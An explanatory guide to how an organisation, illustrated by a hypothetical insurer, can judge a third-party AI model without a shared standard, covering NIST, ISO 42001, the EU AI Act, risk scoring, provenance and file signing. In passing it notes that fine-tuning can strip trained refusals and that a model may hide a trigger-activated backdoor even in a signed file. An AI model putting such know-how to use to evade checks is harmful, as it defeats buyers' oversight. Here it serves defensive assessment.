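# Assessing another party's AI system when no shared standard covers it

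## What has to be decided when no agreed standard covers an AI system?

A third-party AI system is an AI model, service or agent built or run by someone other than the organisation using it. Most organisations that use AI use third-party systems, since few can afford to train their own capable model. In older trades, a buyer can rely on outside rules when judging a supplier's goods, such as the safety mark on a boiler or the licence for a medicine. Such rules cover AI only partly, so an organisation often has to judge for itself whether a system is acceptable.

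Suppose a foreign developer offers an insurer with a few hundred staff a language model that handles the insurer's sample documents about as well as the model it now rents, at a fifth of the price. No regulator has assessed the model and no treaty covers it. The developer has published some test scores and a short account of the training, but nobody independent has confirmed either. The insurer would use the model to draft letters to customers, summarise claims files, and perhaps later approve small claims on its own. It could turn the offer down and keep paying five times as much for a model that may itself have had little outside scrutiny. It could also accept the new model for all of these jobs, or for some of them and on conditions.

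### What a model is, and how people alter it

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively small program that applies them to text. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a person who reads them cannot tell what the model will do. Having the weights is therefore much less informative than having the source code of ordinary software.

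Other people can change a model after its developer has finished with it, for example by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The insurer might fine-tune a model on its own past letters to match its house style. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Users can download an open model and modify it without the developer's knowledge, which makes the original risk controls hard to maintain, according to a July 2024 US government report cited in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

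Distillation means training a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. In the standard form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. If p_T(y|x) is the teacher's probability for token y after text x, and p_S(y|x) is the student's, training reduces the average of −Σ p_T(y|x) log p_S(y|x), which is smallest when the two agree. Someone who can reach the teacher only through an online service can do a rougher version by collecting its answers and training the student on them as ordinary text. The student may pick up the teacher's habits and mistakes even if the two share no weights, so there can be more than one correct answer to who made the model.

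Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory and money. A common method replaces each weight w with s × q, where q is a small whole number and s is a scale shared by a block of weights. With four bits, q can take only 16 values. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at four, plus a little for the scales. Rounding shifts most weights by no more than half of s. Most answers stay the same but some change, so test results for the full-precision model apply only approximately to the quantised one.

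How much a user can detect depends on their access to the system. With white-box access, the user can examine the model's weights and the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. With black-box access, the user can only send inputs and see the outputs. Some online services fall in between because they also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Even full white-box access does not reveal the training data.

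### The forms in which a system arrives

The insurer's model could come as a download. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. The insurer would run the model on its own computers, with white-box access, and could disconnect them from the internet. It would need the hardware and staff to do this. It could also compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file does, to check that the model it is using in November is the one it tested in March. The hash does not establish who trained the model.

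The developer might instead host the model and sell access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The insurer then has black-box access, and every request sends its customers' documents outside the company. The developer can update the model, or change the standing instructions that accompany each request, without changing the service's name. The insurer can also lose access. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that on June 12, 2026, three days after the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered restrictions on foreign access to it, and Anthropic withdrew the model from public use. The government later lifted the restrictions. A foreign customer who had built a claims process on the model in those three days would have had no model to run it with in the meantime, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

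If the insurer uses a reseller, the reseller may pass requests on to the developer or run a copy of the weights on its own machines, possibly quantised, fine-tuned or both. The insurer still has the same black-box access, but one more company handles its data. The insurer's contract will often be with the reseller alone, and the reseller may know little more about the training than the insurer does.

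A model can also be part of a product that the insurer bought for other reasons, such as claims-management software with a new "summarise" button. The insurer may not know which model it is using, and the vendor can swap one model for another in a routine update. The insurer cannot easily test the model either, because the product adds the vendor's instructions to each request and shows only the finished summary. In practice, the insurer mainly has to rely on writing to the vendor to ask what the product contains.

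Finally, the system may be an agent, a term Qiao and colleagues use for a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment with relatively little human intervention. An agent that approves claims would need to open files, query a database and issue payments. The underlying model could have come by any of the routes above and be just as opaque. But the insurer can see a great deal of what the agent does, because the agent acts on the insurer's own systems, where the insurer grants the permissions and can log each action.

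### What an agreed low-risk zone would supply

Suppose the insurer, the developer and the regulators of both countries had agreed in advance to accept certain uses or systems without further case-by-case checks. Those uses and systems would form an agreed low-risk zone. For the insurer to rely on it, the agreement would have to contain several things.

The parties would need to agree on which uses of AI systems they accept, and a list of approved models would not be enough. They might accept version 3 of a model for drafting letters that a clerk reads before posting, but not for approving claims unattended. Each agreement therefore has to cover a specific combination of version, use and conditions of use, and a change in any of them requires a new decision. The parties would also need common tests, with the same procedure and pass mark, so that a result from one country means the same in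 the other. They would have to agree on who may run the tests, how old a result may be, and which documents the insurer can accept without repeating the work. The insurer would also need recourse when something goes wrong: a party it can notify, a party that has to answer, and a body that can settle a dispute over who pays.

No agreement in force supplies all of this for AI systems in general. Several supply a piece.

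The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a declaration in October 2024 on products with embedded AI. According to eTrade for all's *UNECE launches declaration on products with embedded AI calling for global cooperation*, it covers consumer electronics, medical devices and industrial machinery, and builds on a framework for voluntary cooperation between governments. The University of Stirling, whose honorary professor Markus Krebsz developed the underlying principles, says the central recommendation is that products comply with common international standards. The policy database entry AGORA's *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024) lists risk assessment and conformity assessment (checking a product against stated requirements) among the contents, but the list comes from a machine-generated summary that an editor has not yet reviewed. According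 to an unsigned news item, *UNECE issues declaration on AI embedded products*, low-risk products need only minimal supervision, and the field lacks consistent definitions. The declaration begins to define which products common rules would cover, but governments can choose whether to adopt it. A file of weights or a bare API is also hard to classify as a product with embedded AI, so the declaration might cover the summarise button but probably not the model that the foreign developer is offering.

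A more complete design exists only on paper. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty with an attached protocol that would sort AI systems into tiers by their risk to global public safety, where risk means likelihood times severity:

- Tier one, negligible risk: no coordinated global restrictions. Governments may regulate these systems or leave them alone, though a harmonised liability scheme might still apply.
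- Tier two, manageable risk: everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence under common global standards, which could require outside safety evaluations and good enough security to keep the weights from thieves.
- Tier three, tolerable risk: only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Tier four, unacceptable risk: nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist.

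The same proposal includes an agency to set standards and a mechanism to adjudicate disputes, so it at least sketches every element the insurer would want. But even if states adopted it, it would classify models by their risk to global public safety, and a model whose risk is "negligible" in that sense can still leak medical records or reject valid claims, which are the kinds of harm the insurer needs to assess. Nearly everything an ordinary company buys would fall into tier one, for which the scheme prescribes no common tests. Cass-Beggs and colleagues intend this, because they want global restrictions to be proportionate to global risks.

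The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and it classifies AI systems mainly by use. Pricing life or health insurance for individuals is high-risk and carries heavy duties. Summarising internal reports falls into what the European Commission calls minimal risk, where the Act imposes no specific requirements and the EU encourages voluntary codes of conduct. If the insurer operates in the EU, it can use these categories to see which duties apply, but they don't assure it that a particular model is sound, because a model can be unreliable or have been tampered with even when its use is minimal-risk in law. The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, but these do not amount to approval of any one model. The Act does not cover military and national security uses.

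Voluntary frameworks from standards bodies such as NIST in the United States and the international organisation ISO help more with how to carry out an assessment than with how to judge the results, and the White House has not published its own framework for evaluating models. Most other governments have not set up arrangements for this either. Qiao and colleagues reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on indicators such as incident reporting, or supply chain security and the governance of open-source models. The review could have missed unpublished arrangements, but an outside company could hardly rely on those.

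### How far the United States and China had got

Talks between the United States and China matter here because a standard shared by the two countries would settle many cases at once. MacCarthy and Schonander write that China's models are almost all open source. A cheap and capable model from abroad is therefore quite likely to be Chinese.

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, both announced after a summit in September. The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to AI (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, and in mid-November public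 statements still left open who would staff it (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Most relevant for a company is that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Exchanging testing methods would still fall some way short of accepting each other's results.

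When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Donald Trump said that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a later interview in which Bessent described an agreement that humans must be involved in major military actions and spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. None of these statements places any commercial system inside or outside a zone.

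MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the US-China talks should, for now, be a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining and no aim of a treaty "or even shared norms". They say that trust is too low for anything else, and that a 2024 meeting in Geneva drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. They disagree with people such as the former US official Chris McGuire, who wants agreements that constrain both countries' AI to some degree. Their case is reasonable, but following it would leave companies without a common standard for longer.

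### Dividing the problem

Without an agreed standard, the insurer has to work out where the system came from, how it behaves, and what happens if either answer is wrong.

The first question concerns provenance, the record of who made a model, from what data and earlier models, and who has changed it since. Provenance affects legal matters, such as licences and sanctions, and whom the insurer could pursue after a failure. It also helps in deciding what to test. For example, if a reseller has fine-tuned the model, it is worth checking whether the original refusals still work. But even a complete and accurate record does not show that the model reads claims files well.

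The insurer has to run the system to learn how it behaves, preferably on the insurer's own documents and in the setting where the system will be used. Good results are evidence about inputs like those tested. They are weaker evidence about unusual inputs, and very weak evidence about whether the model has a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has deliberately built in to appear only when a particular trigger is present.

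The third question depends far more on the job than on the model. If a clerk reads every letter before it goes out, a bad draft wastes a few minutes, but an agent that can issue payments unattended could pay thousands of wrong claims over a weekend because of the same fault. The insurer also has the most control here. It cannot make a foreign developer disclose training data, but it can decide what the system may access, how much it may pay out, and who reviews the result. The answer also depends on how the model is delivered. Running downloaded weights on an isolated machine largely removes the risk of customer data reaching the developer, whatever the developer's intentions, while an insurer that sends claims files to a hosted model has to rely on a contract to protect that data.

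## Which existing frameworks can guide the decision, and what do they leave open?

Several existing frameworks describe how an organisation can examine a supplier's AI. Before relying on one, the organisation should check whether the framework is binding, whose evidence it accepts, and whether it sets a pass mark, the level at which a system counts as acceptable. None of the main frameworks sets a pass mark that would settle the insurer's case, though some require a supplier to hand over information.

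### What NIST asks a buyer to do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, call it the de facto operational standard for AI governance in the United States. Its use is voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST is also revising it. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Those changes do not concern suppliers, so the parts described here may stay largely the same.

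NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities inside the organisation. Map covers what the system is for, what it contains and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers how the organisation responds to the risks it finds. Three of these functions explicitly address suppliers. Under Govern 6, the organisation needs policies on third-party risks, including infringement of someone else's intellectual property, and a contingency plan in case a high-risk third-party system fails. Under Map 4, it identifies the risks of every component, including third-party software and data. Under Manage 3, it monitors the supplier's system for as long as it uses it.

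NIST's companion *AI RMF Playbook* suggests more detailed actions, and organisations may adopt as many or as few as they like. It suggests that buyers set policies on thorough testing of the system and on how much they need to know about a supplier's training data, algorithms, assumptions and limitations. It also suggests asking whether independent parties can audit the system. It treats sparse documentation and an inconsistent release schedule as signs of risk, and advises dropping third-party systems that exceed the buyer's risk tolerance.

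A buyer using NIST's framework can accept evidence from the supplier, its own staff or outside assessors. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) doesn't set a pass mark and leaves each organisation to choose its own risk tolerance. Under Measure 2.6, the organisation is then expected to demonstrate that the remaining risk is within that tolerance.

### A supplier that answers every question, and one that refuses

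Suppose the insurer uses the four functions to assess the foreign developer's model, and the developer answers every question. Under Govern, before anyone sees a test result, the insurer's directors write down how much risk they will accept. No more than one letter in 200 may reach a customer with a wrong sum or date. They name a manager to make the decision, and they keep the contract for the present model running for six months in case the new one fails.

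Under Map, the staff list the three intended jobs (letters, summaries and small payments) and the people an error could hurt in each. The developer names the base model and supplies the licence, a description of the training data, a list of later changes and the known weaknesses, including misreading handwritten figures in scanned documents. NIST expects an organisation to know enough by this point for an initial go/no-go decision. The insurer goes ahead with letters and summaries but stops work on automatic payments, because a misread figure there would lead to a wrong payment without anyone checking it first.

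Under Measure, the insurer runs the model on 600 typical claims files, and on a separate batch with handwritten figures because the developer mentioned them. In the typical files, the model makes a serious mistake in 12 draft letters. Clerks who don't know which drafts are faulty catch ten of them, so two letters in 600, or one in 300, would have reached a customer, which is within the limit. But two failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as about one in 95 (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). NIST asks for measures of uncertainty but does not prescribe how certain the insurer has to be. The insurer also records the risks it could not measure, including the possibility of a backdoor, as Measure 1.1 requires.

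Under Manage, an organisation can mitigate a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The insurer avoids the payments risk, mitigates the letter errors by keeping the clerks, and has its directors sign a note accepting the residual risk (what remains after checks and safeguards). It will check a sample of letters every month and go back to the old model if the error rate reaches a limit set in advance.

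Now suppose the developer sends a price list and a page of test scores and declines every further question. The directors' limit and the fallback contract stay the same because neither depended on the developer. Map changes the most, because the insurer cannot identify the base model, the training data or the licences behind them, and so cannot tell whether using the model would infringe somebody's rights. For this step, the Playbook, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-4.2*, advises tracking third parties that prevent or hamper risk-mapping as a sign of increased risk. But NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show whether it is high or low.

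The insurer can follow both pieces of advice by treating the refusal as evidence about the developer and leaving the unanswered questions open. That evidence is ambiguous, because a company may refuse either to hide something or to protect trade secrets. NIST suggests using testing arrangements that give buyers transparency without exposing proprietary algorithms. The insurer could propose one, and if the developer refused again, trade secrets would be a less plausible explanation.

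The Measure step hardly changes. The insurer still finds two bad letters in 600, because the model works the same way whether or not its developer answers questions. But the insurer loses the warning about handwritten figures and may never think to test them. In the Manage step, it could reject the model, limit it to documents without customer data, or ask for protection in the contract. The framework permits all of these, so two insurers could follow every step honestly and reach opposite decisions. NIST does not specify which unanswered questions should disqualify a supplier. An insurer would do well to decide that during the Govern step, before a good test result makes the gaps easier to overlook.

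Even a willing supplier may be unable to answer. HSCC's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), written for American healthcare organisations and based partly on the NIST framework, warns that buyers often cannot see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source projects. The vendor of the claims software with the "summarise" button could likewise be unable to see all the AI components in its own product.

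### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. It is voluntary unless a customer or contract requires it. One of its controls requires a process for making sure that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's own approach to responsible AI. Another requires the organisation to divide responsibilities between itself and its suppliers, partners and customers. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

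Unlike the NIST framework, the standard supports formal certification. An outside body audits the management system and issues a certificate if it meets the requirements. However, the requirements apply to the organisation, which still chooses its own criteria for acceptable AI risk. If the foreign developer holds a certificate, the insurer learns that the developer has a process for assessing risks and that an auditor found it working. The auditor need not have checked whether the model reads claims files correctly. The certificate may also cover only one division of the company, so the insurer should check its scope as well as its date.

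### What the EU obliges a model developer to disclose

The EU AI Act gives some buyers a legal right to information that NIST can only recommend asking for. Kurtz and Krawiecka summarise the duties on general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55 as technical documentation, copyright compliance and transparency about training data. Article 53 requires a model's provider, usually its developer, to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must be good enough for those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act.

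An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer can still protect trade secrets, so its description of the training data may be quite general.

Whether the insurer benefits depends on how it gets the model. If it builds its own letter-drafting tool on the developer's API and puts the tool into service under its own name, it is probably the provider of an AI system and can ask for the documentation. The software vendor built the "summarise" button on the model, so there the developer owes the documentation to the vendor, and the insurer depends on what the vendor passes on.

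The Act also exempts developers from preparing this documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. The exemption doesn't apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Exempt developers must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. The insurer could therefore have full access to a downloaded model's weights but less written information than a customer of a hosted model would get. The exemption could cover many of the cheap Chinese models that a European company might consider.

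The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. For models already on the market by then, the Act as passed gave developers until August 2, 2027 to comply. It also let the European Commission start fining developers on August 2, 2026. High-risk uses have a separate timetable. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so an insurer with a high-risk use should take its deadline from the amended text rather than from older guides, which generally give August 2, 2026.

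Under the EU AI Act, the developer writes the Article 53 documentation, though the EU's AI Office can demand more information and evaluate a model. Even for most high-risk uses, providers assess their own systems' conformity. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

### Rules for public buyers and for insurers

US federal agencies buy AI under instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. These instructions bind the agencies and apply to suppliers through contracts. The office's memorandum M-25-22, of April 2025, tells agencies to keep suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, to avoid dependence on one supplier, and to secure the right to monitor a system's performance. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before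 using it. An agency that cannot see the code, model or data has to test another way, such as by querying the service and examining the outputs. A third memorandum, of December 2025, set the minimum documentation for purchases of language models, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card (a short standard description).

Each agency decides whether the evidence is good enough. It must stop a high-impact use that does not meet the required practices, but those practices are mostly activities such as testing and monitoring, and they do not set a common error rate. A private insurer is not bound by these rules, but it could ask the developer for the documents that a federal agency would get, which a supplier with government customers should already have. The 2025 memoranda replaced versions only about a year old, so a buyer copying these questions should check for a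 newer set.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and more than twenty states had issued it by 2025. The bulletin explains how regulators will apply existing laws, such as those against unfair trade practices, and adds no new ones. Regulators expect an insurer to have a written programme for its AI that covers how it acquires and checks other parties' systems. Where appropriate, the insurer's contract with a supplier should provide audit rights or a qualified auditor's reports, and should require the supplier to cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

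The bulletin comes closer to setting a pass mark than the other frameworks do, because it requires decisions made with a supplier's system to meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. If a clerk may not reject a claim on some ground, the insurer may not use a model to reject it on that ground either. The bulletin still leaves open how many unintentional errors are acceptable.

*Advanced Technology Operationalisation Framework for Financial Institutions & Vendors* (Savinykh and Bucicoiu, 2025), a best-practice paper without legal force, starts from the same principle that the institution remains accountable for whatever it deploys. It finds that financial regulators' requirements about vendors are inconsistent and do not always explain what the vendor should contribute. It also cites a Luxembourg survey in which respondents rated auditability as good or very good for only 56% of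 AI uses, a significant fall from the previous survey. The paper proposes a standard documentation card on which vendors would state the risks and limits of their own products. The card could help a small insurer, which has little power to make a large developer fill in the insurer's own forms. But vendors would adopt it mainly to win business, and a developer with plenty of customers might not bother.

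### Turning answers into scores

Many buyers summarise a supplier's answers as a score. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) sets out 62 security controls, which an assessor scores from 0 to 3 on evidence that others can inspect. For a model's provenance, 0 means "untracked", 1 "stated", 2 "documented" and 3 "cryptographically signed". For checks on suppliers, 0 means none, 1 questionnaires, 2 tracked checks and 3 periodic reviews. An insurer that had only sent the developer a questionnaire would score 1 for supplier checks, even if the developer had answered every question. A cryptographic signature helps to show who vouched for a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but the record could still be wrong.

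These numbers only show rank order. Going from 0 to 1 need not be worth as much as going from 2 to 3, so a sum of scores has no clear meaning. The sum can also hide a disqualifying weakness. Suppose one supplier scores 3 on access control, version control, penetration testing, incident response and rollback, and 0 on provenance, for a total of 15 out of 18. A second supplier scores 2 on all six, for a total of 12. If the first supplier's model turns out to derive from one whose licence forbids commercial use, the insurer will have to withdraw it despite its higher total.

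Huang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by separating mandatory controls from compensating ones, which can stand in for each other. They rate the strength of a defence as

strength = min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score).

If a defence has mandatory scores of 3 and 0 and a compensating score of 2, its strength is min(0, 2) = 0. With mandatory scores of 3 and 2 and compensating scores of 1 and 3, it is min(2, 3) = 2. Each known type of attack is then rated for feasibility, also from 0 to 3, using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. If any core defence against an attack has strength 0, the attack gets the highest feasibility score, 3.

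They tried the scheme on five open-source AI projects, using 15 controls that an assessor can check in a public code repository. For each of 54 types of attack, they multiplied feasibility by an impact score, which they fixed at 2, and added up the results. They then recalculated the totals as if each project had raised a common set of up to eight controls to the top score. The totals fell by between 7% and 18% across the five projects. For KServe, software for running models, the total fell from 198 to 184. But the highest score for a single attack stayed at 6 in every project, the maximum possible with an impact of 2. KServe had 19 attacks at the highest feasibility both before and after the improvements. A buyer who saw only the totals would not know that the worst attack in each project still scored the maximum.

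Letting the weakest control determine the overall result doesn't work well. When Huang and colleagues treated all controls as mandatory, every project got the worst possible total, 324, both before and after the improvements, so the totals no longer distinguished careful projects from careless ones. A buyer therefore has to choose which few weaknesses are disqualifying, a policy decision that the scoring method can't settle. The experiment also didn't test the scales for provenance or supplier checks, which were not among the 15 controls.

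The scores depend to some extent on who assigns them. Two assessors independently scored two of the projects. They agreed on 18 of 30 scores and differed by more than one step on only one. Huang and colleagues consider this stable enough for their purposes. That seems fair for the totals, but a single step from 1 to 0 on a mandatory control can move an attack to the highest feasibility level. In both projects, one assessor gave a 0 and the other a 1 on whether the project published checksums or signatures for its releases.

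### Does the paperwork reduce harm?

The two assessors disagreed mostly where a project's documents described a practice but nothing in the repository showed that anyone enforced it. For KServe's vulnerability scanning, one gave 0 and the other 2. Critics often say that risk-management frameworks reward the document in such cases. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, describes the Map function as urging companies to document every step of an AI system's development. The framework for financial services that the US Treasury issued in February 2026 has 230 control objectives, according to Mitratech, which sells risk-management software. An insurer with a few hundred staff could spend its whole assessment budget on a list that long and have nothing left for running test files.

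Critics also argue that harm often comes from how a model, its users and an organisation's procedures interact, so each company can reduce the risks of its own part without making anyone safer. Suppose the developer documents a low error rate, the software vendor documents a secure connection, and the insurer documents that a clerk reads every letter. If the clerk has 40 seconds per letter, wrong letters will still go out, even though everything in the three files is true. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger argued in 2006 that firms' routines can screen out information about the risks that a regulator wants them to find. NIST accepts part of this criticism, saying that using its framework will not by itself change an organisation's culture or give it the right incentives. A better score under Huang and colleagues' scheme does not establish that harm has fallen either, because the scheme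 does not estimate how often attacks occur.

Defenders of documentation reply that it makes later checks and liability possible. If the developer states in writing which base model it used, the insurer can test the statement and hold the developer to it. If the insurer's directors write down their limit of one bad letter in 200, a regulator can check whether the insurer kept to it. NIST advises organisations that shut down a faulty system to preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review.

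Voluntary documents can acquire legal weight. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, from the law firm Crowell, suggests that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs judging whether a company took enough care. Mitratech describes a May 2025 case in which Home365, a property management company, settled with Pennsylvania's attorney general over allegations that its AI platform had contributed to delayed repairs and unsafe housing. According to Mitratech, Home365 was not protected by having bought the tool from a vendor. The case is weak evidence about the law, because a settlement decides no legal question and Mitratech has an interest in buyers worrying about their suppliers. It does show that a state was willing to pursue the company using the tool.

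Either side can be right, depending largely on what the documents contain. A thick file can help a company defend itself as easily as it can help a plaintiff suing it. EPIC notes that the Manage function also urges companies to stop using tools that an evaluation has found untrustworthy, and a file can only lead to that if it records results. An outsider can check almost nothing in "A clerk reviews every letter," but if the file says "Clerks reviewed 4,100 letters in October and corrected 83," an auditor can compare that figure with September's. If corrections have halved, the auditor has reason to ask whether the model has improved or the clerks are reading faster.

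## Can an organisation find out where a model came from?

A supplier's documents usually begin with where the model came from, and an outside organisation can check part of that account. If it has the model file, it can establish almost beyond doubt who released the file and whether anyone has altered it since. It can often work out which earlier model the file descends from, if that earlier model is public, but it can rarely confirm what data the developer trained on.

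### The developer's word

The easiest evidence to get is a statement from the developer. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because its answer comes from its training text or the operator's standing instructions and may name another company.

A developer's statement can mislead by what it leaves out. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. VentureBeat reports that the announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, a developer posting as Fynn passed Cursor's network traffic through a program that displays each request and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Anysphere confirmed the connection within hours, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake.

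Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) names Kimi as the base model and describes what Anysphere added. The company first trained the model further, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. An Anysphere executive said Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. Moonshot responded that it was proud to have provided the foundation and that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement. VentureBeat still thought Cursor might not have met the licence's attribution terms at first.

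Outsiders learned of Composer's base model because someone had left a label in place. According to Fynn, the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of inspection, and Cursor soon blocked it again. The House Homeland Security Committee, which examined Anysphere and two other companies in 2026, warns that people can rename an adapted model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

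A buyer's questionnaire could easily miss an omission like this. If a buyer had asked who developed Composer 2, Anysphere could have answered "we did" with some justification, since it did most of the training. The insurer would do better to ask its developer which weights the training started from, and to have the answer written into the contract.

### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model, covering its intended uses, training data, test results and known weaknesses. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, a card can also include a tag naming the model's parent. The person who uploads the model writes the card and may leave any of it out. The card is still somewhat better evidence than a sales announcement, because it is public, it has a standard place for the parent's name, and people who know the parent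 model may notice a false entry.

An AI bill of materials lists the models, data and software in a system in a format that software can read. For the claims software with the "summarise" button, it might list the base model and its version, the fine-tuning dataset, and each software library, with a hash for every item. If someone later discovers a fault in one library, the insurer can search the lists for all its products in minutes, which it could not do with 40 suppliers' cards written in prose. But the vendor compiles the list from what its own suppliers disclosed. If the vendor had bought a model like Composer 2 before anyone revealed its base, the list would have included Composer 2 but not the base model.

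### Signing a file and checking it

A digital signature adds something that a hash lacks, the identity of whoever approved the file. The signer holds two linked keys, a private one for making signatures and a public one with which anybody can check them. For a downloaded model, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and lists the hashes in a manifest.
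2. The developer signs the manifest. If H is the hash function, the signature is σ = Sign(private key, H(manifest)).
3. The insurer downloads the files, the manifest and σ. It gets the public key by some other route, such as the contract, because anyone who could replace the files on a website could replace a key there too.
4. The insurer runs Verify(public key, H(manifest), σ), which succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly this manifest.
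5. The insurer hashes each file itself and compares the results with the manifest.

Step 5 fails if anyone has changed even one of 70 billion weights, and step 4 fails if an impostor has written a new manifest to match altered files. Many developers now use Sigstore, a free signing service, so that they don't have to guard a private key for years. The signer logs in to an account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log.

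When both steps succeed, the insurer knows that the holder of the key or account approved these exact files, but not who trained them. Anysphere could have signed the weights of Composer 2 on launch day, and every check would have passed even though its customers knew nothing about Kimi. If a developer hides a backdoor in a model and then signs the file, the signature is still valid. Signing protects the insurer against someone tampering with the files on their way from the developer, unless that person has stolen the key.

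A developer's signature also doesn't cover a model that someone has changed, even for a good reason. If a reseller quantises the developer's 140-gigabyte file to 35 gigabytes, the smaller file has a different hash, so the signature no longer matches. The reseller can sign the new file, but the insurer then has to trust the reseller's claim that it quantised the original. With a hosted model, the insurer never receives a file to hash, so it needs other checks.

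### Signed identities for agents

Signed identities for AI agents have the same limit. Suppose a garage uses an agent to send repair estimates to an insurer's claims system. The garage can give its agent a cryptographic identity, for example under SPIFFE, a standard for issuing identities to running programs. It can also publish an Agent Card, which Kurtz and Krawiecka describe as a structured file declaring an agent's capabilities and how to authenticate it. Agent Cards are part of A2A, a protocol Google published in April 2025 so that agents from different organisations can find each other and delegate tasks.

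With these in place, the insurer can confirm that an estimate came from the garage's agent and not from a fraudster imitating it. But the garage wrote the card, so the capabilities listed on it are unverified claims. The garage could also replace the model inside the agent without changing the agent's identity, much as a new employee can take over a shared company email address.

The garage's agent may pass part of the job to a parts supplier's agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that agents rarely verify such chains of delegation cryptographically, and that organisations rarely settle who is accountable along them. The insurer would then know who delivered the estimate but not who produced the figures in it.

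### Signed records of how a model was made

A developer can sign records of how a model was trained and released, as well as the finished file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes such signed statements, called attestations, for both stages. The training record would identify the datasets, code, software environment, main settings, hardware type and run log. The release record, an AI bill of materials, would cover the file format, any program code bundled with the weights, the results of security scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs. Each record would contain the hash of the model it describes, so that nobody could attach it to a different model.

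The buyer would then set up an automatic gate that checks each model's records and allows, quarantines or blocks it. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that can run code while loading. The gate quarantines the model, logs what is missing, and requests a safer format or evidence of origin. If the model tries to open unexpected network connections when the team loads it in an isolated test environment, the gate blocks it.

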